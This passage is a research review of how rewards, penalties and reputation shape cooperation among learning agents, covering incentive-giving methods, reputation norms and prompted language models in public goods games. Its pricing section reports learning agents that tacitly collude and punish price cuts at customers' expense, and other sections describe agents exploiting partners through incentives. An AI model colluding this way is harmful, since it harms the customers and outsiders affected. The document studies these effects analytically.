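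Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't connect a reward given in one episode with what the recipient does many episodes later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) built that connection into the training procedure.

Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate network, the incentive function, which decides how much to reward every other agent for what it has just done. Training repeats four steps:

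1. The agents play an episode and reward one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the rewards it received as part of its payoff.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have improved its own payoff in the second episode, after allowing for the cost of the rewards.

The fourth step uses the chain rule. If η is a parameter of the incentive function, θ′ is the recipient's policy after its update and *J* is the giver's payoff from the game, then

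d*J*/dη = (dθ′/dη) × (d*J*/dθ′)

The first factor is how much the reward changes the recipient's policy, and the second is how much that change is worth to the giver. With several recipients, the giver multiplies the two factors for each one and adds up the results.

For example, suppose one more unit of reward for cooperating makes the recipient 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its update, and the giver gains 3 whenever the recipient cooperates. The extra unit then earns the giver 0.3 on average in the next episode. If the recipient already cooperates half the time, the giver gives away 0.5 on average by offering the unit, so a giver that subtracts this full amount will offer less. This may be a mistake, because the recipient's new behaviour could last for many episodes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the rewards given away can drive them to zero before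 they have had a measurable effect, and suggest looking further ahead than one update.

#### Results

The method was tested in a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and moving to the lever costs 1. The best possible total for two agents is therefore 9. Ordinary learners never found a cooperative solution. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving rewards sometimes did, but their results varied widely between the 20 runs. Agents with the new method came close to 9. In a version with three agents, where two had to pull the lever, they came close to the best possible total of 8.

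In Cleanup, a sequential social dilemma, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. When two agents had incentive functions, one cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward was close to that of agents that a central controller had trained to maximise their joint reward. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

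These totals count only payoffs from the games. Including the rewards would have inflated them, because the giver's cost affects only the training of its incentive function. As a later paper by Kong and colleagues points out, the rewards aren't deducted from the giver's earnings.

The method also requires the giver to know how the recipient learns, and in the main version the giver had direct access to the recipient's policy. In another version, agents estimated one another's policies from observed actions and still solved Escape Room, but took longer.

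#### Rewards that lose their aim

Yang and colleagues proved that two agents that can reward each other for either cooperating or defecting converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that the rewards for defecting shrink during training. This result depends on each agent knowing exactly how the other will learn.

In Cleanup, rewards were less accurate. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the apple picker with scripted partners. For much of training, it gave a much larger reward for clearing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner rarely missed by then and it had forgotten the difference. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected the same kind of forgetting in agents that punish. The apple picker's forgetting would do little harm as long as its partner kept cleaning, but a partner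 that was still learning might discover that it could earn the reward without cleaning.

### Gifts sized by their benefit

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, replaced the learned incentive function with a formula. Their agent, called LASE, gives each partner a share of its own reward that depends on how much the partner's last action helped it. With two players, the share is

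(value of what the partner did − value the agent expected) / (value of the partner's best action − value of its worst)

All the values are the agent's own estimates of its future reward. To work out what to expect, it predicts how likely its partner is to take each action. With more than two players, the agent also divides by the number of partners, so that it never promises more than it has. If the result is negative, it gives nothing.

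The gift therefore depends on how surprising the partner's cooperation was. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the agent and defection is worth 4. If the agent thinks the two equally likely, it expects 7, so it gives a cooperator (10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = 50% of its reward. If it expects cooperation 90% of the time, it gives 10%, and if it is certain of cooperation, it gives nothing.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LASE agents ended up cooperating about 93% of the time, whereas ordinary learners defected. The shrinking gift may be one reason the LASE agents didn't always cooperate. LASE also did better than Yang and colleagues' method in the Coin Game, Cleanup, a snow-clearing game and a hunting game, with five training runs each. As with the punishment methods, the researchers were comparing their own method with older ones. They mention that Yang and colleagues' method needs a suitable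 limit on reward size in each game.

The agents kept giving after they had learned to cooperate. Over the last 10,000 episodes, they gave away between 7% of their reward in the hunting game and 35% in Cleanup. We would expect this from the evolutionary models, since rewards have to continue for as long as people cooperate. However, gifts don't directly reduce the group's total reward.

Gifts also affected who benefited. In Cleanup with four agents, one did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game itself, but received gifts from the other three. The group scored 0.80 for equality, where 1 means equal rewards. Agents trained to maximise the group's total earned more altogether, but their rewards were less equal, at 0.50, because two of the four earned nothing.

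### Exploitation by givers and recipients

An agent that rewards its partner regardless of what the partner does will support free riders. LASE is meant to avoid this. When Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent in Cleanup with three scripted partners, it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that always went for apples. When they put one LASE agent with three ordinary learners, it induced one of them to clean, so everyone else could pick apples. The group did about as well when they replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximise the group's total reward, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

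Recipients might still learn to extract larger gifts. LASE gives most to a partner whose help it didn't expect, so a reliable partner receives less. In the two-player example, a partner that always cooperates soon receives nothing. One that cooperates half the time, unpredictably, receives half of LASE's reward whenever it cooperates, or a quarter of that reward per round on average. Whether the partner gains overall depends on what it loses in the game by defecting. Tests with scripted partners can't reveal this problem, because those partners don't learn to seek gifts. The ordinary learners could have withheld help to get larger gifts. The fact that one of them learned to clean is some evidence against a severe problem, at least in that game.

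A giver can also take advantage of a recipient. When Yang and colleagues paired an agent that had an incentive function with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. Cooperating was sensible for the learner, because the rewards made it worth more than defecting. But the pair's total payoff was about −3, halfway between the −2 that two agents with incentive functions got by cooperating and the −4 that mutual defection would have given.

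Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing incentives in this way. Agents in their setup can't refuse a reward, and Kong and colleagues also don't test what would happen if agents could turn down gifts.

### Similar games in separate studies

LASE, Kong and colleagues' gift method, can be compared with the fines that Tang and colleagues tested two years later, because three of the games are nearly the same. Two researchers also worked on both papers. In the snow game, where four agents can earn at most 120 in total, LASE came close to the maximum and the punishment method reached 119.6. In the hunting game, where the maximum is 20, LASE again came close and the punishment method reached 19.0.

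Both methods did so well that these games can't show which is better. The totals also account for the incentives differently. Gifts cancel out when the group's rewards are added up. Fines and the reward given up to impose them don't cancel out, but Tang and colleagues leave both out of their totals. Their paper includes no method based on gifts, and they say it is an open question how punishment and reward might work together.

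### A reward and a penalty in the same environment

Direct comparisons among learning agents seem to be scarce. Two studies come close, both with incentives from the designer rather than from other agents.

#### Passing on a key

Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for its partner, who can't see who left it. Keeping the key brings no further reward, so the difficulty is mostly learning that dropping it helps.

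Most of the standard methods they tried did worse than random behaviour. Ordinary policy gradient agents succeeded, though unreliably, once they could see their own previous action. Malenfant and Richards then changed these agents' rewards in two ways:

- A bonus of 1, paid once, for dropping the key after opening the door. The agents learned to open both doors sooner than with the normal rewards.
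- A penalty for every step an agent kept the key after opening its door. The agents seemed to avoid the key altogether.

The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 per step in one place and 1 in another. At either rate, the penalty can add up to much more than the bonus. An agent that opens its door at step 50 and keeps the key until the episode ends at step 150 loses 50 or 100 units.

An agent that chooses at random among the six actions holds the key for about five more steps before dropping it. It loses 2.5 or 5 units in that time, while opening the door earns it less than 1. Until it learns to drop the key quickly, it does better by never picking it up. The same problem arises when a penalty leads an agent to sit out a public goods game.

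A single penalty as large as the bonus might also have caused some avoidance. Suppose opening the door earns 0.5, and an agent that has opened it drops the key half the time. On average, the agent earns 1 with a bonus of 1 for dropping the key, but 0 with a single penalty of 1 for still holding it at the end, the same as if it had never touched the key. The experiment fits the theory, but it can't show how much of the avoidance came from using a penalty and how much from repeating it at every step.

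#### Two moral signals

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed training signals based on moral theories. One agent, which follows a norm of conditional cooperation, loses 5 points if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Another, which represents the virtue of kindness, gains 5 points whenever it cooperates. The agents play in pairs for 10,000 rounds and learn by Q-learning. Each sees what both players did in the previous round.

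The two signals are equal in size but apply in different situations. The reward favours cooperation with everyone. The penalty favours neither response to a partner who has just defected, so an agent may settle on either. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 2 each, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 1. The results in the table are calculated from these payoffs, not simulated, and assume a selfish partner that gives enough weight to later rounds and finds its best reply.

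| Agent's signal | Agent's response to defection | Payoffs per round (agent, selfish partner) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperating | Cooperates | 1, 4 | 5 |
| Penalty for defecting against a cooperator | Cooperates | 1, 4 | 5 |
| Penalty for defecting against a cooperator | Defects | 3, 3 | 6 |

The reward makes the agent cooperate reliably, which leaves it open to exploitation. The penalty can produce an agent that returns defection for defection, so a selfish partner does best by cooperating. But two such agents can also get stuck in mutual defection, because neither is defecting against a cooperator and so the penalty never applies. They then earn a total of 4, whereas two agents with the reward would cooperate and earn a total of 6.

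These differences come from when each signal applies, not from whether it is a reward or a penalty. A reward of 5 given only for cooperating with partners who have just cooperated would leave the same gap as the penalty does. A penalty of 5 for every defection would teach the agents to cooperate with everyone, as the reward does. The theory predicts little difference between reward and penalty here because the number of rounds is fixed, nobody can leave and the agents explore at random at first.

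The equal size of the signals also matters little, because the signals replace the game's payoffs instead of adding to them. When an agent learns only from the moral signal, that signal doesn't have to outweigh any gain from defecting, so a signal of 0.05 would favour the same actions as one of 5.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used the same signals in populations of 16 agents that chose their partners. Some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. Researchers have since used similar signals to train language models.

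### What a matched comparison would need

Each of these comparisons changes something besides the sign of the incentive:

| Comparison | Reward | Penalty | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malenfant and Richards | 1, once, for dropping the key | 0.5 or 1 for each step of holding it | Total size and frequency |
| Tennant and colleagues | 5 for any cooperation | 5 for defecting against a cooperator | The situations in which it applies |
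| Kong and colleagues and Tang and colleagues | A share of the giver's reward | A fine that also costs the punisher | The learning method and the effect on the group's total |

A matched test of incentives from a designer would give penalties and rewards the same trigger, size and timing. It would also use an environment that agents can leave or avoid, because theory predicts a difference there. Existing methods could be adapted to test incentives between agents. Yang and colleagues' incentive function can only produce rewards of zero or more. Kong and colleagues' formula produces negative values when a partner does harm, but they set these to zero. Allowing negative values in either method would let the same agents fine as well as reward one another, using the same information and giving up the same amount of their own reward.

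Such a test should also measure welfare, because an evolutionary model suggests that rewards and penalties affect it differently. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) calculates how much an institution should spend on each to make the population as well off as possible. It is often best to spend nothing on punishment unless players copy more successful players very reliably.

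## Reputation and repeated encounters among learning agents

Agents can respond to others' past behavior by choosing whom to help, without giving up payoff to fine or reward them. Refusing to help a defector punishes it without lowering the refusing agent's own payoff, as in Rockenbach and Milinski's experiment with people. The agent needs to know how its partner has behaved, either from the partner's reputation or from earlier encounters with it.

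### How a reputation rule works

Most studies of reputation use the donation game, in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm for this game into an action rule, which determines whom an agent helps given everyone's reputation, and an assessment rule, which determines how an agent's reputation changes after it acts.

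Stern Judging, the best-known assessment rule, gives the donor a new standing based on what the donor did and whether the recipient's standing was good or bad. The table compares it with three other common rules.

| What the donor does | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Shunning | Image Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
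| Helps a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Suppose that *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, and that everyone uses Stern Judging and helps only good recipients. An agent that refuses a good recipient saves 1 but falls into bad standing. If it then needs help, the next donor refuses it, and it loses 5. That donor saves 1 and stays in good standing. If the donor had helped, it would have lost 1 and fallen into bad standing.

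The same decision can therefore reward or punish. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, describe the good as those who deserve the reward of help and the bad as those whom others should punish by refusing it. The punishment is mild, because the refused agent only misses a benefit and can regain its good standing with its next act as a donor. But the group forgoes a net gain of 4 with each refusal.

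Stern Judging also removes the incentive for second-order free riding, because an agent that helps a defector loses 1 unit and its good reputation. Under Image Scoring, an agent that refuses to help a bad recipient becomes bad itself and may lose 5 units later, so it again has a reason not to punish. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, cooperation in standard evolutionary models is highest under Stern Judging, closely followed by Simple Standing, while Shunning and Image Scoring generally can't support cooperation rates above 50%.

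In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own rule for judging donors, and the rules of more successful tribes spread. Stern Judging was the most successful rule, even among the 256 possible rules that can also take the donor's previous standing into account. Pacheco and colleagues attribute this to its clarity, because every encounter offers exactly one good move and one bad one.

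*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* points out that judging others takes time and effort, so agents can free ride on other agents' judgments.

### Learners that fail to use reputations

The evolutionary models show that cooperation can be stable under Stern Judging, but they don't show that agents will learn to cooperate from their own experience. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ten Q-learning agents. In each of 10,000 episodes, the agents played 200 randomly matched prisoner's dilemmas. A central authority assigned reputations by Stern Judging, with rare errors.

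The agents mostly defected. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, they did hardly any better than under a rule that labels everyone bad. An evolutionary model of the same situation predicts about 70% cooperation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the agents reached only about 40% cooperation.

Defection remains an equilibrium even when agents have reputations, because an agent gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody pays attention to it. Reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where cooperating benefits an agent only if enough others also cooperate.

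#### Agreeing on labels and on judgments

Anastassacos and colleagues identify two coordination problems. One is agreeing on what the labels mean, since "good" and "bad" are just the numbers 1 and 0 to the agents. Under Stern Judging, a population can cooperate fully by helping only agents labelled 1, and everyone in it keeps the label 1. It can cooperate just as well by helping only agents labelled 0. Everyone then keeps the label 0, because an agent that helps a 0 or refuses a 1 becomes a 0.

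Agents often fail to cooperate when a population contains both types, because each type keeps its own label, helps its own kind and refuses the other. In a group of ten with five of each, an agent meets its own type only 44% of the time, so more than half of encounters end in mutual defection even though every agent is willing to cooperate.

The other problem is agreeing on how to assign the labels without a central authority. In a decentralised version, a randomly chosen agent judged the two players after each encounter. Judges received no direct reward for judging well, so they could learn to do it only from its indirect effect on how others later treated them. The agents quickly learned to defect regardless of the labels, which made the labels meaningless and gave judges even less to learn from.

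#### Two remedies

The researchers first replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that helped only partners labelled 1. Under Stern Judging, with a benefit of five times the cost, two fixed agents out of ten were enough to steer the other eight towards cooperation. The learners adopted the fixed agents' strategy, so the fixed agents also determined what the labels meant.

The other remedy was an "introspective" reward, which trained each agent on a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get against a copy of itself. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, an agent earns 4 against its copy if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so the introspective part is in effect a bonus for cooperating. If that part has a weight of more than 20%, always cooperating earns a higher training reward than always defecting, even when no agent looks at reputations.

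Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%, because the agents sometimes split over which label to help. When it was combined with seeding, only 5% of the agents had to be fixed to get at least 90% cooperation under Stern Judging.

Cooperation was harder to achieve in the decentralised version. Seeding half the population produced only 30% cooperation among the learners, and adding introspection raised this to 80%. In three quarters of cases, the agents settled on Image Scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing and is therefore easier to agree on. These agents learned to use reputation, but they had a training bonus, and fixed partners made up half the population.

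### Learners that succeed

More recent work is more encouraging. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), a summary of doctoral research, reports that 500 Q-learners learned to cooperate under Stern Judging and Simple Standing without seeding or added reward. Under Image Scoring and Shunning they learned to defect, as the evolutionary models would suggest. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) also found that Q-learners could sustain cooperation under Stern Judging.

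In Chiva Gil's populations, agents that helped only partners with good reputations at first competed with agents that always defected. Once enough agents helped selectively, the whole population quickly moved to cooperation. Populations reached this tipping point with fewer selective helpers under the Stern Judging norm than under Simple Standing.

Populations were more likely to reach this point if updates were more random, or if the size of an update depended on how often the agent had taken that action in that situation. Chiva Gil also found that what the agents observe matters. In these simulations, agents saw both their own reputation and their partner's, while Anastassacos and colleagues write that their agents learned from the partner's reputation alone. An agent that can't see its own reputation has trouble connecting its refusal to help now with not being helped later, which may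 explain much of the earlier failure.

The mathematics also suggests that the difficulty lies in reaching cooperation, not in keeping it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives when selective helping is stable among Q-learners under Image Scoring. If γ is the discount factor and *q* is the probability of seeing a partner's reputation, the condition is

γ*q* > *c*/*b*.

If the benefit is five times the cost and the discount factor is 0.9, agents need to see their partner's reputation at least 22% of the time. The calculation assumes that agents always refuse bad partners and only have to learn whether to help good ones, which is why it can hold under a rule that failed in Chiva Gil's simulations. When reputations are almost always visible, a discount factor γ > *c*/*b* (the ratio of cost to benefit) is enough for any of eight more elaborate norms, including Stern Judging. Anastassacos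 and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2, which easily meet this condition.

### Learning how to judge

In all of these successes, the designer chose the assessment rule. Two recent methods let agents learn it.

#### Reputation that changes the training signal

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Learning with Reputation Reward, or LR2. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Every agent had one network for deciding whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation *P* was a running average of the ratings it received, and it learned from

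[β + (1 − β)*P*] × (its payoff from the game).

The constant β determines how much reputation matters. At β = 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation learns from its full payoff, while one with a reputation of 0 learns from only 60% of it. LR2 therefore includes a training penalty whose size depends on the neighbours' ratings. Each neighbour learns to rate by estimating how a rating will change the other agent's policy and thus the rater's own later payoff, much as agents learn to give rewards in Yang and colleagues' method. Raters also receive a small penalty for disagreeing with other raters.

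The agents reacted more strongly to bad conduct than to good. Defectors' reputations stayed below 0.1, while cooperators' reputations were only about 0.75 when the temptation to defect was high. This gap can be enough to give cooperation the higher payoff after adjusting for reputation. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 1, a lone defector earns 1.3, and all four neighbours cooperate. Before the adjustment, a cooperator earns 4 and a defector 5.2. With β = 0.6 and reputations of 0.75 and 0.1, the cooperator learns from a payoff of 3.6 and the defector from 3.3. With β = 0.7, the figures are 3.7 and 3.8, so defection again gives the higher payoff.

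The simulations were just as sensitive to β. The table gives the percentage of agents that cooperated, depending on what a lone defector earned.

| Assessment rule | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2, β = 0.5 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| LR2, β = 0.6 | 82 | 55 | 33 | 15 |
| LR2, β = 0.7 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Image Scoring | 80 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| Simple Standing | 52 | 47 | 42 | 37 |
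| Shunning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern Judging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.6, the value Ren and colleagues used in most of these tests, the fixed rule Simple Standing outperformed LR2 at the two highest temptation levels, although they write that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed rules. The size of the penalty mattered more than whether the agents had learned the rule.

The complete failure of Stern Judging is compatible with Chiva Gil's result because the games differ. On the grid, an agent makes one choice that applies to all four neighbours. If it has both good and bad neighbours, it can't help the good ones and refuse the bad ones, so any choice breaks the Stern Judging rule for some of them. Contributors to a common pool have the same problem.

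Ren and colleagues also tested whether seeing reputations was enough to produce cooperation when those reputations didn't affect the agents' training signal. With a mild temptation of 1.1, where a lone cooperator lost 0.1, 95% of agents cooperated, compared with none when agents saw only their neighbours' past actions. With a temptation of 1.3 and a loss of 0.3, no agents cooperated, whereas 98% did under LR2.

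LR2 also depends on almost all agents using it. At β = 0.6 and a temptation of 1.30, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when a tenth of the agents ignored reputation and learned only from the game, and to zero when three tenths did. This is a serious weakness when agents have different owners, because each owner would prefer its own agent to ignore the penalty. With eight neighbours instead of four, only 1% cooperated even when all agents used LR2.

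#### Reputation learned from payoffs alone

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the penalty. They argue that LR2 can discourage cooperation when payoffs are negative. If an agent loses 0.3 by helping a partner that gives nothing back, then at β = 0.5 it learns from a loss of 0.3 if its reputation is perfect but only 0.15 if its reputation is 0, so a perfect reputation doubles the loss.

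In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a private opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1. At each step it does three things:

1. It combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network, which is a form of gossip.
2. It decides whether to cooperate, based on its opinion of its partner and on what others think of the agent itself.
3. It revises its opinion of the partner in light of their last two encounters.

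The agent learns all three steps from its payoffs in the game. Nothing in the training signal makes a high number better than a low one.

Song and colleagues first put a single COOPER agent among nine programmed agents that defected against anyone whose reputation was 0.5 or lower. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until its reputation passed the threshold and the others began to help it. When it was well connected in the network, its good opinion of those partners spread by gossip, and they began to cooperate with one another too. In a more varied population, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with agents that helped unconditionally, because it could exploit them.

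Song and colleagues then had ten COOPER agents learn together in a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. The ten agents cooperated 73% of the time in a network where a few of them were highly connected. COOPER did better than LR2, a standard policy gradient method, and two methods that anticipate how other agents will learn. The highlighted comparison with LR2 used a lower cost of 0.1 because LR2 struggled when the cost was 0.3. COOPER had a moderate advantage in a version of the Coin Game.

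Several changes reduced cooperation considerably:

| Change | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None (10 agents, honest gossip, opinions start at 0) | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| Agents can misreport their opinions | 47% |
| All opinions start at +1 | 38% |
| All opinions start at −1 | 56% |

Song and colleagues suggest that gossip takes longer to reach everyone in a larger network. The larger groups also trained for no more steps than the small one, so they may have needed more training. Cooperation never emerged when agents couldn't use their own encounters to form opinions, while removing gossip reduced cooperation but didn't eliminate it. Any two agents met about five times per episode, so some of the cooperation probably came from repeated play rather than reputation.

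The norm that emerged was also strange. When every agent was connected to every other, an agent that had just cooperated lowered its opinion of its partner by about 1, and an agent that had just defected raised it by about 1. The agent then cooperated if its opinion was above −0.3. Two such agents alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. Each earns 0.2 in one round and nothing in the next, half of what steady cooperation would give.

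Song and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium because an agent that defects out of turn gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3, which leaves it with 0.2 over two rounds, the same as if it had followed the norm. But in their simplified description, each agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so a partner that always defects would go unpunished. It would earn 0.5 every other round, or 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 for following the norm. If the full policies work the same way, these agents cooperate but do not deter defection. A high rate of cooperation among learners therefore does not prove that they have learned to enforce it. Testing them against a persistent defector would show whether they have.

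### When agents disagree about reputations

Punishment can also spread disagreement when agents' opinions of one another are private. Pires and Santos (2025) call this the punishment dilemma in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*. If one agent refuses to cooperate with a partner it considers bad, an observer who considers the partner good sees an unprovoked defection. The observer then refuses to cooperate with the first agent, which looks unprovoked to others, and disagreements multiply.

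Disagreements about reputation cause the most trouble under the strictest rule, Stern Judging. If a donor and an observer disagree about 10% of recipients, equally often in each direction, the observer disapproves of the donor's choice in all of these cases under Stern Judging. Under Simple Standing, the observer disapproves only when the donor refuses someone the observer considers good, which happens 5% of the time. An agreed public record avoids this problem, but someone has to maintain it.

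Pires and Santos study a different remedy in an evolutionary model, where adaptive players represent people. They add an artificial agent that has a fixed strategy and that observers judge only by its actions. A small share of encounters with this agent was enough to help players better distinguish cooperators from defectors, which increased cooperation under most norms.

A designer could also let a central program choose the assessment rule. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) describes a program that observes a sample of encounters, selects a rule for the whole population and receives a reward equal to the rate of cooperation. The program learned to sustain high cooperation, but did worse when it observed fewer encounters. Its reward doesn't include the cost of cooperating or any effect on outsiders.

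### Repeated play without reputation

When the same agents keep meeting, each can rely on its own memory of the other. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* analyses two Q-learners that play the donation game repeatedly and remember only the last round. It finds two cooperative strategies that can be stable.

With the strategy known as Grim Trigger, an agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. This is stable if γ > *c*/*b*, because a defector saves *c* once and loses *b* − *c* in every later round. With Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an agent cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different ones. A single defection is then followed by one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. The defector saves *c* and loses *b* − *c* once, so it needs a higher discount factor:

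γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*)

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the discount factor must be at least 1/3 to sustain cooperation under Grim Trigger and at least 1/2 under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. If the benefit is less than twice the cost, one round of punishment isn't enough to deter defection at any discount factor.

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is milder than Grim Trigger and does better in practice. Learning agents sometimes try actions at random, and under Grim Trigger one random defection ends cooperation permanently. Cooperation recovers under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and the simulated agents learned this strategy reliably.

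Tit-for-tat, in which an agent copies the other's last move, isn't stable among these learners. If agents are patient enough for tit-for-tat to deter defection, the best reply to it is to cooperate unconditionally. Something similar happens in the evolutionary models, where cooperators who don't punish replace punishers once everyone cooperates.

Patience is a trait in people, but a designer can usually set how much a trained agent values future rewards through its discount factor. Raising the discount factor can make cooperation possible without adding any reward or penalty. The agents must also be able to recognise each other and remember what happened, since an agent with no memory can't respond to a defection.

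### Cooperation that harms outsiders

These conditions apply equally to cooperation that a designer doesn't want. Two sellers face a social dilemma when they set prices. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Cooperation here means keeping prices high, so customers pay more.

Suppose each seller earns 10 per round when both prices are high and 6 when both are competitive, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for one round. If the other responds with two rounds of competitive prices, undercutting gains 5 immediately and loses 4 in each of the next two rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses have a present value of 7.4, so undercutting is unprofitable. At 0.5, their present value is only 3, so undercutting is profitable. It breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.72.

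*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning programs could discover this kind of punishment. The simulated sellers could see the previous round's prices but had no other way to communicate, and they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The sellers' extra profits were smaller when they gave less weight to the future, as the example suggests.

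Other researchers doubt that high prices always reflect a learned threat. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that they can also arise because the programs explore too little to discover that undercutting pays. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* describes a similar effect in a donation game without any memory, where punishment is impossible. Q-learners that start with optimistic estimates can keep cooperating if their exploration rate is below

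1 − √(*c*/*b*),

or 55% when the benefit is five times the cost. Defecting would still earn them more, but they don't explore enough to learn this.

If prices are high because sellers explore too little, better learning methods should bring them down, but if sellers have learned to punish price cuts, better learning may make the high prices more secure. The forced price cut is useful evidence because it can reveal a response that never appears while both sellers keep their prices high.

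The cause makes no difference to the customers. In the example, the sellers together earn 8 more per round than under competition. This counts as a gain in the group's welfare, but customers lose at least that much. A shared reputation could make this worse, since sellers could treat undercutting as bad conduct and refuse to deal with anyone who does it. Smit and Santos found a related problem within a population, where some norms for judging members of one's own group and other groups led to unfair outcomes.

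### Whether reputation changes the ranking of reward and punishment

Evolutionary models suggest that reputation could affect whether reward or punishment better promotes cooperation. In De Silva and Sigmund's analysis, reward leads to cooperation more reliably than punishment once players know enough about each other. But in dos Santos and Wedekind's simulations of larger groups, a reputation for punishing promoted cooperation better than one for rewarding.

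No study of learning agents seems to have compared reward with punishment when agents have reputations. Dasgupta and Musolesi combined punishment with reputation and found that reputation didn't make costly punishment worthwhile for their agents, but they didn't test rewards. The work on Stern Judging, LR2 and COOPER compares how much agents cooperate under various kinds of reputation and without it. These studies can't show whether reward or punishment works better, because an agent that helps those with good reputations and refuses to help those with bad ones is rewarding and punishing at once.

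A test would need agents that can give up some of their own payoff to reward others, and agents that can do the same to punish others. Each type would be tested with and without a visible record of who has rewarded or punished. The record would have to distinguish rewarding and punishing from ordinary cooperation. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* includes this kind of record for rewards in its evolutionary model.

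## Groups of language models, prompted and trained

A language model can respond to an incentive through its prompt or through training. A model told in its prompt that free riders pay a fine may decide differently in that game, but its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same. Training on the game changes the weights, so a fine can affect how the model plays from then on.

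Most experiments use prompted models, because prompting takes much less compute than training. These experiments show which habits a model has from earlier training and whether a new rule changes its choices. Only experiments that train models on the game can show directly what a group learns from penalties and rewards.

### Prompted models that can punish each other

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, draft of June 2026) repeated a human experiment with language models in place of people. Groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game from the worked example, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token contributed. In one version, players could punish another player anonymously by paying 1 token to take 3 away from them. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

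Among people, the option to punish had raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them slightly at every size:

| Parameters | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
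| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

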